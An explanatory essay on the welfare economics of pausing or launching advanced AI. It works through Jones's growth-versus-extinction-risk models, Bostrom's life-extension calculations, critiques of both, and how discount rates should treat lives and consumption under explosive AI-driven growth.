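A pause gives up growth in exchange for safety, and how worthwhile that is depends on how much people would have enjoyed the growth. Jones built two models of the choice. In one, society decides how many years to run a dangerous AI before shutting it off for good. In the other, it either launches the AI once or never does. The answer in both depends heavily on γ, the curvature of utility. A planner with γ = 1 would accept a one-in-three chance that everyone dies, while a planner with γ = 2 would accept less than a one-in-twenty chance.

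### When to switch the AI off

Suppose that AI makes consumption grow at rate g and has a chance δ of killing everyone in each year that it runs. After T years, expected utility is proportional to

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT).

Now consider running the AI for one more year. This reduces the chance of survival by a fraction δ, which costs δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × c × u′(c). Society should keep going while the gain is larger than the cost, and stop when

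δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives Jones's stopping rule:

v(c) = g/δ.

If growth is 10% a year and the extinction risk is 1% a year, g/δ is 10. Society should then run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States today, it is worth six times a year's consumption.

The population and the discount rate are absent from this rule because each scales the gains and the losses equally.

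Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* shows that if a technology multiplies everyone's utility by k at every future date, it is worth having as long as the chance of surviving its development is above 1/k. This holds even if the discount rate varies, the population grows or shrinks, and other threats to survival come and go, provided the technology doesn't change any of them. A technology that made life ten times better would then be worth developing at any extinction risk below 90%. Ord finds this a little disconcerting, but he points out that someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water and would still be foolish to do so next to a shop that sells one for a dollar. Similarly, if slower and more careful development brings the same technology at less risk, society should choose it.

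Jones calculates how long society should run the AI when growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year:

| γ | Years of AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Markus' Academy (2023), summarizing a lecture by Jones, compares the 55-fold increase to all the growth of the last 2,000 years.

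The differences come from how fast the value of a year of life rises with income. If consumption today is 1 and v(1) is six, then

γ = 1: v(c) = 6 + log c

γ = 2: v(c) = 7c − 1

γ = 3: v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5.

Doubling consumption raises v(c) from 6 to 6.7 with γ = 1, to 13 with γ = 2 and to 25.5 with γ = 3. As consumption grows, people with a high γ soon get most of the benefit it can give them, and then they mainly want to stay alive to enjoy it. With γ = 2, v(c) reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

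If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ falls to five. This is below the current value of life, which is six, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever γ is. The threshold is a risk of 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Below it, society should switch the AI on, and how long to keep it on depends on γ.

Faster growth changes little when γ is 2. With growth of 30% a year, society should stop after five years instead of four and a half, at a total extinction risk of 5%. When γ is 1, it should continue for 80 years, until consumption is 26 billion times today's level, and accept a 55% chance of extinction.

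Rich and poor people should also disagree about how long to run the AI. With γ = 2, everyone would want to stop at the same level of consumption, about $63,000 a year. Someone who consumes half the American average would run the AI for eleven and a half years to get there and accept an 11% risk, while someone who consumes twice the average would never start. For this reason, Jones expects poorer countries to be more willing to take the risk. He also told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

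Even where the stopping rule recommends running AI for a long time, the benefit is fairly small. With γ = 1, forty years of AI raise a survivor's utility from 6 to 10, but there is a one-in-three chance that no one survives, so expected utility rises only to 6.7. With γ = 2, expected utility rises by 1.4%. These gains could easily become losses if the planner slightly underestimated the danger.

### Launch once or never

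Jones's other model puts all the danger at the moment of launch. It also includes births, deaths and the growth that would happen without AI. If people are born at rate b and die at rate m, the population grows at b − m, and total future welfare has an effective discount rate of

r = ρ − b + m.

Jones sets this at 2%. A constant utility of 1 a year is then worth 1/r, or 50. With γ = 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c. As consumption grows at rate g, the 1/c term shrinks at the same rate, so total welfare per person alive at the start is

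U = 7/r − 1/(r + g).

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, and U is 350 − 25 = 325. With AI and 10% growth, U is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Society should launch if the chance of survival times 341.7 is greater than 325. The highest acceptable risk, δ*, is therefore

δ* = 1 − U(no AI)/U(AI) = 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

The best case for AI is a singularity that makes consumption infinite at once. The 1/c term disappears, U is 350, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/350 = 7.1%. Jones derives a formula for this case that makes the reason easier to see:

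δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r),

where v is today's value of a year of life and g₀ is growth without AI. With γ = 2, v = 6 and both g₀ and r at 2%, this becomes

1/(1 + 6) × 1/(1 + 1) = 1/14 = 7.1%.

With γ = 2, the average American already has a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so even infinite wealth could add only the remaining 1/7 of the maximum. Ordinary growth would eventually supply half of that anyway, so AI would add only 1/14 of the maximum. With γ = 3, 1/13 of the maximum remains and AI would add 1/3 of that, so the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is 2.6%.

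| γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones sets γ to 1.01 instead of 1 in this table, which gives utility a ceiling of 106. Getting halfway there from today's 6 would require consumption 2¹⁰⁰ times today's level, a number with 31 digits. With γ at exactly 1, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption gives infinite utility and justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists often assume a γ above 1, but disliking the conclusion isn't evidence about how much people enjoy consumption.

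SIEPR quotes him saying that 10% growth would be "just as good as a singularity." This is roughly true when γ is 2 or 3, where infinite consumption raises the cutoff by at most a couple of percentage points, but it is far from true when γ is near 1.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model of growth. In their best case, machines do all the work and the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware has historically improved, 20% to 30% a year. Their planner may still prefer not to develop AI that can do this if the risk of extinction can't be reduced to zero. They find that only utility without an upper limit overturns this result, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

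The cutoffs in the table come from Jones's 2023 working paper. The final version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), a later set of slides, gives a cutoff of 33% for γ = 1 and "2% or less" for γ = 2 or 3, which is stricter than the table's 4.9% for γ = 2. Discounting may explain the difference. In the 2023 model, cutting the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.5% lowers the cutoff for γ = 2 to 2.2%. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) describes a version in which the planner discounts later generations at a different rate from the one people apply to their own later years. All these cutoffs leave out medical progress, which can raise the acceptable risk to 25% or more.

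### What people's choices reveal about γ

Economists can't observe utility, so they estimate γ from choices about work, insurance and saving. A worker who gets a raise earns more for each extra hour but also needs the money less. These effects cancel when γ = 1, so hours stay the same, but with a higher γ people should work less as they get richer. If each extra hour becomes more tiresome in proportion to the hours already worked, hours are proportional to c^((1−γ)/2). With γ = 2, an 18-fold rise in consumption since 1870 would then have reduced American working hours by about three quarters, but they have fallen by much less.

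In *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), Raj Chetty used labor-supply estimates from 33 studies and found an average γ of about 1. If γ were above 2, people would cut their hours after a raise more sharply than they did in any of those studies. Like the official income elasticity of the VSL, this is evidence against a γ of 2 or more.

Insurance choices point the other way, but they imply an implausibly high γ. Justin Sydnor found in *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010) that many American homeowners paid about $100 a year to lower their deductible from $1,000 to $500, although only around 4% filed a claim each year. The extra coverage was worth about $20 a year on average. For a household that consumes $40,000 a year, utility curvature can explain this choice only if γ is at least about 93. Someone with that γ would refuse a coin flip between losing 1% of their consumption and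 gaining unlimited wealth, which nobody would. The homeowners probably disliked the thought of a large bill or misjudged the odds, so their choices are weak evidence of how fast extra consumption loses value as people consume more.

People's financial choices imply conflicting values of γ. Philip Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* observes that people give up the much higher average return on stocks to avoid risk, as if γ were high, yet save for a future in which they expect to be richer anyway, as if γ were low. If ρ is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year, people should require an interest rate of 3% to save if γ = 1, but 7% if γ = 3. The Splitting Infinity blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* gives a measured γ of about 1.5 but cites no evidence. It also notes that investors who follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule based on γ = 1, take risks that many traders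 consider excessive.

In the stopping model with γ = 1.5, society should run the AI for about eight years and accept an 8% extinction risk. For a single launch, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 10% with 10% growth and 17% with infinite consumption. A γ between 1 and 2 is hard to rule out from any of this evidence, and within that range the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth runs from about 5% to more than 35%.

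A deeper problem with such evidence is that raises, insurance premiums and savings accounts involve levels of consumption people already know something about, whereas the AI models depend on the utility of a whole society consuming 55 times as much. The CRRA function fills this gap by assuming that γ is the same at every level. Suppose instead that utility is logarithmic until consumption reaches four times today's level, and flat after that. Studies of ordinary choices would still find a γ of 1, but the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption would be about 9%, rather than the 100% implied by logarithmic utility at every level. Better measurements of γ among people living today can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

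### Whether new goods raise the ceiling

Trammell argues that it is a mistake to assume a fixed ceiling on utility. He imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would notice that each extra horse adds less utility, and they might correctly conclude that utility from horses has an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today is probably better off than someone with unlimited horses and nothing else. The economists would have been wrong to apply their limit to the future, because new kinds of goods raised the ceiling.

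He models this with a utility function of two variables, consumption c and the range of goods L. A person spreads consumption evenly over all the goods and gets utility from each one separately, so total utility is L times the utility of consuming c/L of a single good. Consuming more of the same goods moves utility toward a ceiling, but that ceiling is proportional to L. If consumption and the range of goods both keep growing, welfare can rise without limit even when γ is above 1.

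This could also explain why people seem to dislike risk more than unequal consumption over time. People save for a richer future partly because it will have better things to buy, so an economist who ignores new goods would underestimate γ. Suppose the interest rate is two percentage points above ρ and consumption grows by 2% a year. The economist would infer that γ is 1. But if the range of goods grows by 1% a year, consumption of each good grows by only 1%, and the true γ is 2.

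History supports some version of this argument. With γ = 2 and a permanent ceiling of 7, an American in 1870 who consumed an eighteenth of today's average would have had a utility of −11, far worse than death. The same γ makes life in 1870 worth living if the range of goods was at least 2.6 times narrower than today. Because a fixed curve is so wrong about the past, it is a weak guide to a future with far more new technology.

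Jones has also moved in this direction. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, recall the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was immensely rich but died of an infection in 1836. They consider new and better goods central to rising utility, because a fixed set of goods can raise it only so far. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) similarly argues that standard growth models understate the benefits of growth because they treat new products as larger quantities of old ones.

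A higher ceiling has a large effect on the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and a singularity also brings new goods that immediately raise the ceiling by 10%, from 7 to 7.7, while the ceiling without AI stays at 7, the cutoff rises from 7.1% to 15.6%. If the ceiling doubles, the cutoff is 54%. Moving from 10% growth to infinite growth changes the cutoff much less. Growth statistics might not show a rising ceiling. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that technology could advance enormously faster without much change in real GDP growth.

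In these calculations, every new good that raises the ceiling counts as a benefit of AI. Some of those goods would arrive later without AI, and a pause of a few years would only delay the rest. An antibiotic would also have helped Rothschild mainly by keeping him alive, which is a different kind of benefit from improving his life. Still, Jones's low cutoffs for γ = 2 and above depend on a fixed ceiling, and there is little reason to think the ceiling is fixed.

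### If growth continues without AI

In Jones's stopping model, all growth ends when society switches off the AI. This makes stopping look worse than it probably would be. Houlden changes the model so that growth and danger unfold over time and consumption grows by 2% a year after the shutdown. In his version of Jones's 40-year case, which has a γ slightly above 1, society would run the AI for 37 years if growth ended at the shutdown, but only 15 years if ordinary growth continued. The total risk falls from 31% to 14%.

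With γ = 1 the new stopping rule is fairly simple. If g₀ is growth without AI, society should stop when

v(c) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ.

The rule differs from Jones's in two ways. Another year of AI adds only g − g₀ to consumption, because some growth would have happened anyway. Extinction is also a greater loss, because it destroys future growth as well as the present standard of living. The last term accounts for this.

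The discount rate no longer cancels out. With 10% growth under AI, 2% growth without it and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, (g − g₀)/δ is 8. If ρ is 4%, society should stop when v(c) reaches 7.5, which takes 15 years, as in Houlden's result. If ρ is 2%, society should stop after 10 years. If ρ is 1%, the threshold is 6, which v(c) already equals, so society should never start. A planner with γ = 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in Jones's version, but here rejects the AI entirely at a discount rate of 1%, which is low but ordinary.

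With γ = 2, society should not run this AI if the discount rate is below 7%. Ordinary growth matters less if AI growth is much faster. At 30% AI growth and a ρ of 4%, it reduces the time a planner with γ = 2 would run the AI from five years to 3.4. Houlden also finds only modest effects when AI growth is that fast, because consumption quickly becomes so high that another 2% a year adds little.

It isn't certain, however, that 2% growth would continue without AI. Jones points out in his slides that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet never pushed American growth above its usual 2% for long. Perhaps each of them only kept growth from slowing down, and AI will do the same. If growth would be zero without AI, the cutoff for an AI that brings 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 12% in the single-launch model with γ = 2. An AI that only keeps growth at 2% has a cutoff of 7.7%. This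 is higher than the 4.9% for an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10%, because extra consumption loses its value so quickly when γ = 2.

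## When AI also lengthens lives

When γ is above 1, the ceiling on utility limits how much wealth can add to each year of life, but not how much utility people can gain from living more years. Someone who lives twice as long at the same standard of living gets twice as much utility. If AI cures diseases as well as making people richer, society is trading years of life for other years of life, which Jones describes as being "in the same units."

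His single-launch model shows how much difference this makes. With 10% growth, total welfare is 7/r − 1/(r + 0.10), where r is the effective discount rate and includes mortality. Suppose that AI also halves mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year. Then r falls from 2% to 1.5%, and

U(AI) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.

Welfare without AI is still 325, so the highest acceptable extinction risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29%, compared with 4.9% without the medical gains.

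| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, nearly all of the increase in the cutoff comes from lower mortality. With γ = 2, the cutoff would still be 26% if AI halved mortality but left growth at its usual 2%. A planner with γ = 3 would not accept a 3% risk of extinction for infinite wealth, but would accept a one-in-four risk for longer lives.

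Births continue at the same rate in this model while fewer people die, so the population also grows faster. Jones shows that the result doesn't depend on this. He imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and all live to the same age. Without discounting, doubling the length of life doubles total welfare, and a planner would accept up to a 50% risk to achieve it. (Longer lives also reverse the usual effect of discounting, since a planner who cares more about the future may accept more risk to get them.)

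Halving mortality is a bigger change in the model than it would be in reality. Jones assumes the same yearly risk of death at every age, so halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which he acknowledges is a large change. But an adult's actual risk of death doubles about every eight years. Halving it at every age would give a 60-year-old the risk of a 52-year-old and add at most about eight years of life. In Jones's model, raising life expectancy from 100 to 108 years lifts the cutoff only from 4.9% to 8.5%, so AI would have to slow aging itself to justify a 29% risk.

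### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom assumes that it would. In his simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, they live another 40 years on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

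(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. With a constant yearly mortality m, a person expects to live another 1/m years. If each year has quality q, those years are worth q/m. Writing 0 for life without superintelligence and 1 for life with it, launching is better when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

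If quality doesn't change, the cutoff is the years gained divided by the new total. Superintelligence that added only 20 years would justify a risk of up to 20/60, or 33%. If it also made each year twice as good, the cutoff would be 67%. With γ = 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the 33% only to 43%.

### Whether a much longer life is worth proportionally more

The 97% figure comes from weighting a year of life in the thirty-first century the same as next year. With a pure rate of time preference ρ, a person's remaining years are worth 1/(m + ρ) instead of 1/m. If ρ is 3%, the 40 years count as 18 and the 1,400 years as 33, which cuts the acceptable risk from 97% to 44%.

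People may also value extra years less when they already expect a long life. Few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining years if they won and killed them if they lost. Bostrom models this with the kind of curve that economists use for consumption, applied to years of life. Health economists' estimates suggest a curvature of about 0.26. The table applies both adjustments to his go/no-go comparison.

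| Average years left after a successful launch | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | 3% discount rate and curvature of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 17% | 8% | 6% |
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 11% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 35% |
| No limit | Just under 100% | 45% | 36% |

In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily." With a 3% discount rate, the exact number hardly matters, since an endless life is worth only slightly more than one of 1,400 years. It matters much more whether AI adds centuries or just a decade or two.

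Even with a curvature of 0.26, a person who doesn't discount the future would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, though they would refuse the coin flip. Olle Häggström, who has written about AI risk for at least a decade, argues in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would find such bargains absurd. He guesses that they wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence, but the health economists' estimates aren't much better as a guide, because they come from questions about lives of ordinary length.

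Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. This view would favor waiting, because the young could lose decades while the old had little left to gain. He argues that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old people are often ill and lonely, which superintelligence might change. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year to have excellent health. The study is good evidence that people over 80 still value life highly, but it can't show whether they would value it as much after several centuries.

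### How far and how soon mortality could fall

Optimists expect AI to do a century's worth of science in about ten years, a possibility that Amodei described in 2024 and that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers. American life expectancy rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century. In Bostrom's undiscounted comparison, another 30 years would justify an extinction risk of up to 43%. But much of the earlier gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which rich countries can't repeat.

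S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in a 2024 study that life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had risen more slowly over the past three decades, as Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports. They conclude, in a passage reproduced in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension* (2024), that no more than 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. They consider radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow aging. Olshansky told Gizmodo in *Will our average life expectancy ever reach 100* that no country could have a life expectancy at birth of 100 this century, yet Jones's model starts with a life expectancy of 100 even without AI.

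This is strong evidence against large gains from medicine as it has worked so far. It is much less relevant to superintelligence, which Bostrom expects to do what Olshansky and colleagues make an exception for. An expert interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits for now* notes that past data can't show whether people will exceed the present limit.

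New treatments would also take time to arrive. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because most medical innovations need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients around the world. Yet in his go/no-go comparison, mortality falls as soon as superintelligence succeeds. At a 3% discount rate, the cutoff would drop from 44% to 31% if mortality fell ten years later, and to 21% if it fell 20 years later. Without discounting, a 20-year lag would lower the cutoff only from 97% to 95%.

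Superintelligence might design better drugs in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to wait for trial participants to age to learn whether a drug extends their lives. Researchers could shorten the wait by testing for signs of aging in the blood, or by simulating the body accurately enough to replace some trials. Even then, someone would have to manufacture the treatments and deliver them to billions of people.

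### Medicine during a pause

All these cutoffs come from comparing launching superintelligence with never launching it. A pause only delays the medical gains, so the number of lives lost depends on how many people die during the delay. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. His model assumes a constant mortality of 2.5% a year so that the average remaining life is 40 years, and it therefore overstates deaths during a short pause about threefold. The figure of 62 million is still an upper limit on the deaths a one-year pause would cause, because even without a pause some people would die before the new treatments reached them.

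A pause could cause fewer deaths if other kinds of AI kept improving medicine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would halt the most advanced AI work, and concedes that the treaty "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities." But a government could stop the training of more capable general systems while letting biologists use existing ones and build specialized models for designing drugs. If these models prevented half of the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, the pause would cause half as many deaths as it would without them.

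Bostrom agrees that better medicine would make waiting less deadly. Suppose people became confident that within five years, treatments would slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then expose them to five years of today's mortality and 45 years at about a tenth of it. Their total risk of death would be about the same as over nine and a half years at today's mortality, and the wait would allow 50 years of safety research. He sees some hope that AI short of superintelligence could speed up longevity medicine, though he notes that progress so far has been slow.

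A reader replying to Bostrom objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom models it as a variation on his main results, which assume that mortality stays constant until launch. The criticism is fair, because that assumption makes each year of waiting look more harmful. However, the evidence on aging could support either waiting or launching. If aging is so hard to slow that specialized AI can't help much, people will keep dying at nearly today's rate during a pause. But superintelligence might then also achieve less than Bostrom expects, which would justify taking less risk to launch it.

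For a pause of a year or two, new discoveries matter less than treatments already in trials, since a drug discovered during the pause would probably reach patients only after it ended. If trials limit the pace of medical progress, delaying superintelligence by a year would delay cures by less than a year, because existing AI could keep supplying candidates to test.

### Who gets the extra years

Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. A commenter imagined a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. Average remaining life expectancy would be 42 years, compared with 40 without the launch, so a planner who maximized only the average would go ahead. The commenter considered this deal horrible and Bostrom's gamble even worse, because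 the gamble would have a 97% chance of leaving nobody alive to have descendants.

Bostrom replied that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it omits the distribution of the years and the diminishing value of extra years. He added that killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same.

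He is right about what the simple model can show, but diminishing returns alone don't resolve the objection. With a curvature of 0.26 and no discounting, a planner would refuse to kill 97% of people for the sake of the rest but would still agree to kill 92%. To rule out killing the 92%, a planner has to object to the killing itself or give extra weight to those who lose the most.

Unequal access raises a similar problem. Suppose everyone faces the risk of extinction but only one person in 20 ever gets the treatments. Average remaining life after a successful launch would be 108 years, which would justify a risk of up to 63%. Yet the other 19 would face the same risk without gaining any extra years, and would benefit only if superintelligence improved their lives in some other way.

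Even with equal access, people would disagree about how much extinction risk to take. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, someone with ten years left would gain by accepting a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 25%. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. A majority vote would give the young more say than a rule based on average life expectancy, but it could still expose them to a risk that only older people had reason to take.

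## Discounting when AI makes consumption grow explosively

Bostrom's 3% rate applies to years of life. Governments mostly discount money, at a rate that also allows for people getting richer. With ordinary growth, this allowance adds a few percentage points to the rate. If AI made consumption grow by 30% a year, it would add so many that a dollar ten years away would be worth about a cent today. Lives don't lose value as people get richer, so an analyst who discounts them like money can reach the wrong answer about a pause.

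### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a person gives up one dollar today, invests it at a yearly rate r, and gets back e^(rt) dollars after t years. Today's loss of utility is u′(c₀), where c₀ is present consumption. The later gain is e^(rt) × u′(c_t), and the planner multiplies it by e^(−ρt) because it comes later. The transfer just breaks even when

u′(c₀) = e^(−ρt) × e^(rt) × u′(c_t).

With the CRRA function, u′(c) is c^(−γ). If consumption grows at rate g, the value of an extra dollar shrinks by a factor of e^(−γgt), and the condition holds only if

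r = ρ + γg.

This is the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. It gives the social discount rate, the return a dollar must earn to justify saving it. The first term compensates for the delay, and the second for giving the dollar to someone richer.

With ρ = 1% and γ = 1.5, the rule gives these values:

| Growth of consumption | Discount rate | Value today of $1 in ten years |
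|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 67 cents |
| 10% | 16% | 20 cents |
| 30% | 46% | 1 cent |

Suppose an AI is ready to start ten years of 30% growth, and a pause delays it by a year. In year ten, people consume 15 times as much as today instead of 20 times. That loss is more than five times what they consume now, but a person today would give up only about 6% of one year's consumption to avoid it. The loss at the end of the first year is 35% of today's consumption, but it reduces welfare about four times as much as the loss in year ten. Most of the harm from lost growth therefore comes early, before people are rich.

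Early spending is hard to justify for the same reason. If growth is 30% a year, a dollar spent today has to save about $100 in ten years to be worthwhile. That standard is hard to meet for a safety program that only protects future wealth, but the main benefit of a pause is that people survive.

### Why lives don't shrink like money

It is a mistake to discount deaths at 46% while keeping today's VSL of $10 million, because people who are 20 times richer would pay far more to stay alive. This combination counts a death ten years from now as a loss of about $100,000, which makes preventing extinction seem hardly worthwhile.

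In Jones's case with γ = 2 and ū = 7, if consumption rises to ten times today's level, a year of life is worth 69 times a year's consumption at that new level. That is 690 in units of today's annual consumption, compared with 6 now. An extra unit of consumption is then worth one hundredth as much as today, so the future life-year is worth 690/100 = 6.9 in today's terms, slightly more than a life-year now.

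The general formula shows why. The value of a future life-year in today's consumption is

e^(−ρt) × [u′(c_t)/u′(c₀)] × [u(c_t)/u′(c_t)] = e^(−ρt) × u(c_t)/u′(c₀).

The first bracket converts future money into today's money, and the second is the value of a life-year in future money. The term u′(c_t) cancels, leaving only ρ and the utility of being alive, which can rise from 6 to at most 7.

At 30% growth, consumption takes 7.7 years to increase tenfold. With ρ = 1%, a life-year at that date is worth 6.4 today. An analyst who kept the old value of 6 and discounted it at the Ramsey rate of 61% would get 0.056, which is 115 times too low. At 2% growth, the same mistake over the same period would undervalue the life-year by only 28%, which is easy to miss in an ordinary project.

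The growth terms cancel only if the VSL and the discount rate come from the same utility function. American agencies assume that the VSL rises in proportion to income. With a γ of 2, this assumption means discounting lives at a rate of ρ + g. When growth is 30%, that rate is 31%, so a death ten years away counts for less than 5% of a death today. When growth is 2%, the rate is only 3%.

British officials had a simpler solution, a separate discount rate of 1.5% for health that leaves out the effect of rising wealth. Freeman and Groom (2026) describe it in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report that the British Treasury commissioned, but they recommend valuing health in money, letting that value rise by about 2% a year, and then discounting it like everything else. With the growth rate and γ then in official use, both methods give nearly the same answer. But keeping the 2% figure in an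 economy growing at 30% would again make future lives almost worthless.

In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, the consultant Hayden Holmes points out that people can't save or trade health as they can money, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health when they are older. This is a reason to doubt that people's impatience for money is a good guide to the discount rate for life-years, though a choice about one's own old age doesn't settle how a government should treat later generations.

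When valuing a pause, the planner should discount deaths from extinction and deaths from delayed cures at the same rate, about ρ. Faster growth reduces only the present value of the lost consumption. The more explosive the expected growth, the more the decision depends on comparing the deaths a pause would prevent with the deaths it would cause by delaying cures.

### When nobody knows how fast growth will be

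The Ramsey rule takes growth as known. If yearly growth varies at random around an average g, with a standard deviation of σ, the rule becomes

r = ρ + γg − ½γ²σ².

The last term, the precautionary term, lowers the rate. An extra dollar helps most in a bad year, so the possibility of bad years makes saving more attractive. With γ = 1.5 and σ = 2%, the reduction is under a twentieth of a percentage point. Freeman and Groom recommend a reduction of half a percentage point because of rare economic disasters, which ordinary year-to-year variation doesn't capture.

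Uncertainty about AI is different, because an early surprise could persist for decades. Suppose growth has an even chance of being 2% or 30% permanently. With ρ = 1% and γ = 1.5, the two possible discount rates are 4% and 46%. A planner should average the present value of a future dollar across the two cases, rather than the rates. A dollar received in ten years is worth 67 cents today in the slow case and 1 cent in the fast case. The average is 34 cents, equivalent to a discount rate of 10.8%, whereas averaging the two rates gives 25%.

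The rate also falls as the horizon lengthens, from 22.8% for a dollar one year away to 5.4% for a dollar 50 years away, and it approaches 4% at longer horizons. The cases with high rates soon contribute almost nothing to the average, so the lowest rate eventually determines the result. Martin Weitzman made this argument in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998). Christian Gollier, a French economist, derived declining rates from long-lasting uncertainty about growth itself.

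Gollier also noticed a puzzle in Weitzman's reasoning. A dollar invested for ten years at either 4% or 46% grows to about $50 on average, which suggests a rate of 39% instead of 10.8%. If the planner averages future amounts this way, the rate rises with the time horizon toward the highest possible rate. Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle together in 2010. Nearly all of the $50 comes from the 46% case, where people are so rich that they hardly need it. When the planner weights each outcome by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome, both calculations give a declining rate.

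In the example, almost all of the 34 cents comes from the future where growth stays at 2%. Money saved for ten years from now is therefore mainly insurance against AI failing to raise growth.

Evidence from the past supports only a modest decline in long-term discount rates. Freeman and Groom studied British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found its swings too small and too short-lived to lower these rates much. They got a substantial decline, of 0.75 percentage points over a century, only when they allowed for uncertainty about which long-run pattern of growth the country is in. But their plausible range for average growth is 1% to 1.75%, so their schedule of discount rates doesn't cover a takeoff driven by AI.

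### When most people's consumption does not take off

Average consumption can grow fast while most people's consumption grows slowly. Suppose everyone starts with the same consumption, which then grows by 30% a year for one person in ten and by 2% for the other nine. After ten years, average consumption is about three times today's. An analyst who applied the Ramsey rule to that average, with the same ρ and γ, would value a dollar in year ten at 17 cents.

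The dollar is worth 67 cents to each of the nine people who have hardly gained and 1 cent to the rich one. If all ten share it equally, it is worth 60 cents. The welfare lost to a pause therefore depends on who would have received the lost growth. When AI enriches only a small group, a delay may reduce welfare only slightly even if the lost output is very large in dollars.

This would change if the government taxed the winners and shared out the gains. The first few years of growth would then greatly help people who would otherwise have stayed poor, and a delay would hurt them more. A planner who counts broad prosperity as a benefit of AI should have some reason to expect that the gains will be shared.

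Inequality affects the value of survival much less, because with γ = 2, consuming ten times as much raises the utility of a year of life only from 6 to 6.9.

### The rates governments use

American agencies follow Circular A-4, the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the 2003 version, they had to discount at both 3%, the rate for consumption, and 7%, a rate for private investment. In November 2023 OMB replaced both with a single rate of 2%. OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023) derived this rate from 30 years of yields on ten-year Treasury securities, which averaged 1.7% after inflation, and added 0.3 percentage points to convert to a different measure of inflation. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB planned to update the rate every three years and also added a schedule of declining rates, from 2% for effects up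 to 2079 to an eventual 1.1%.

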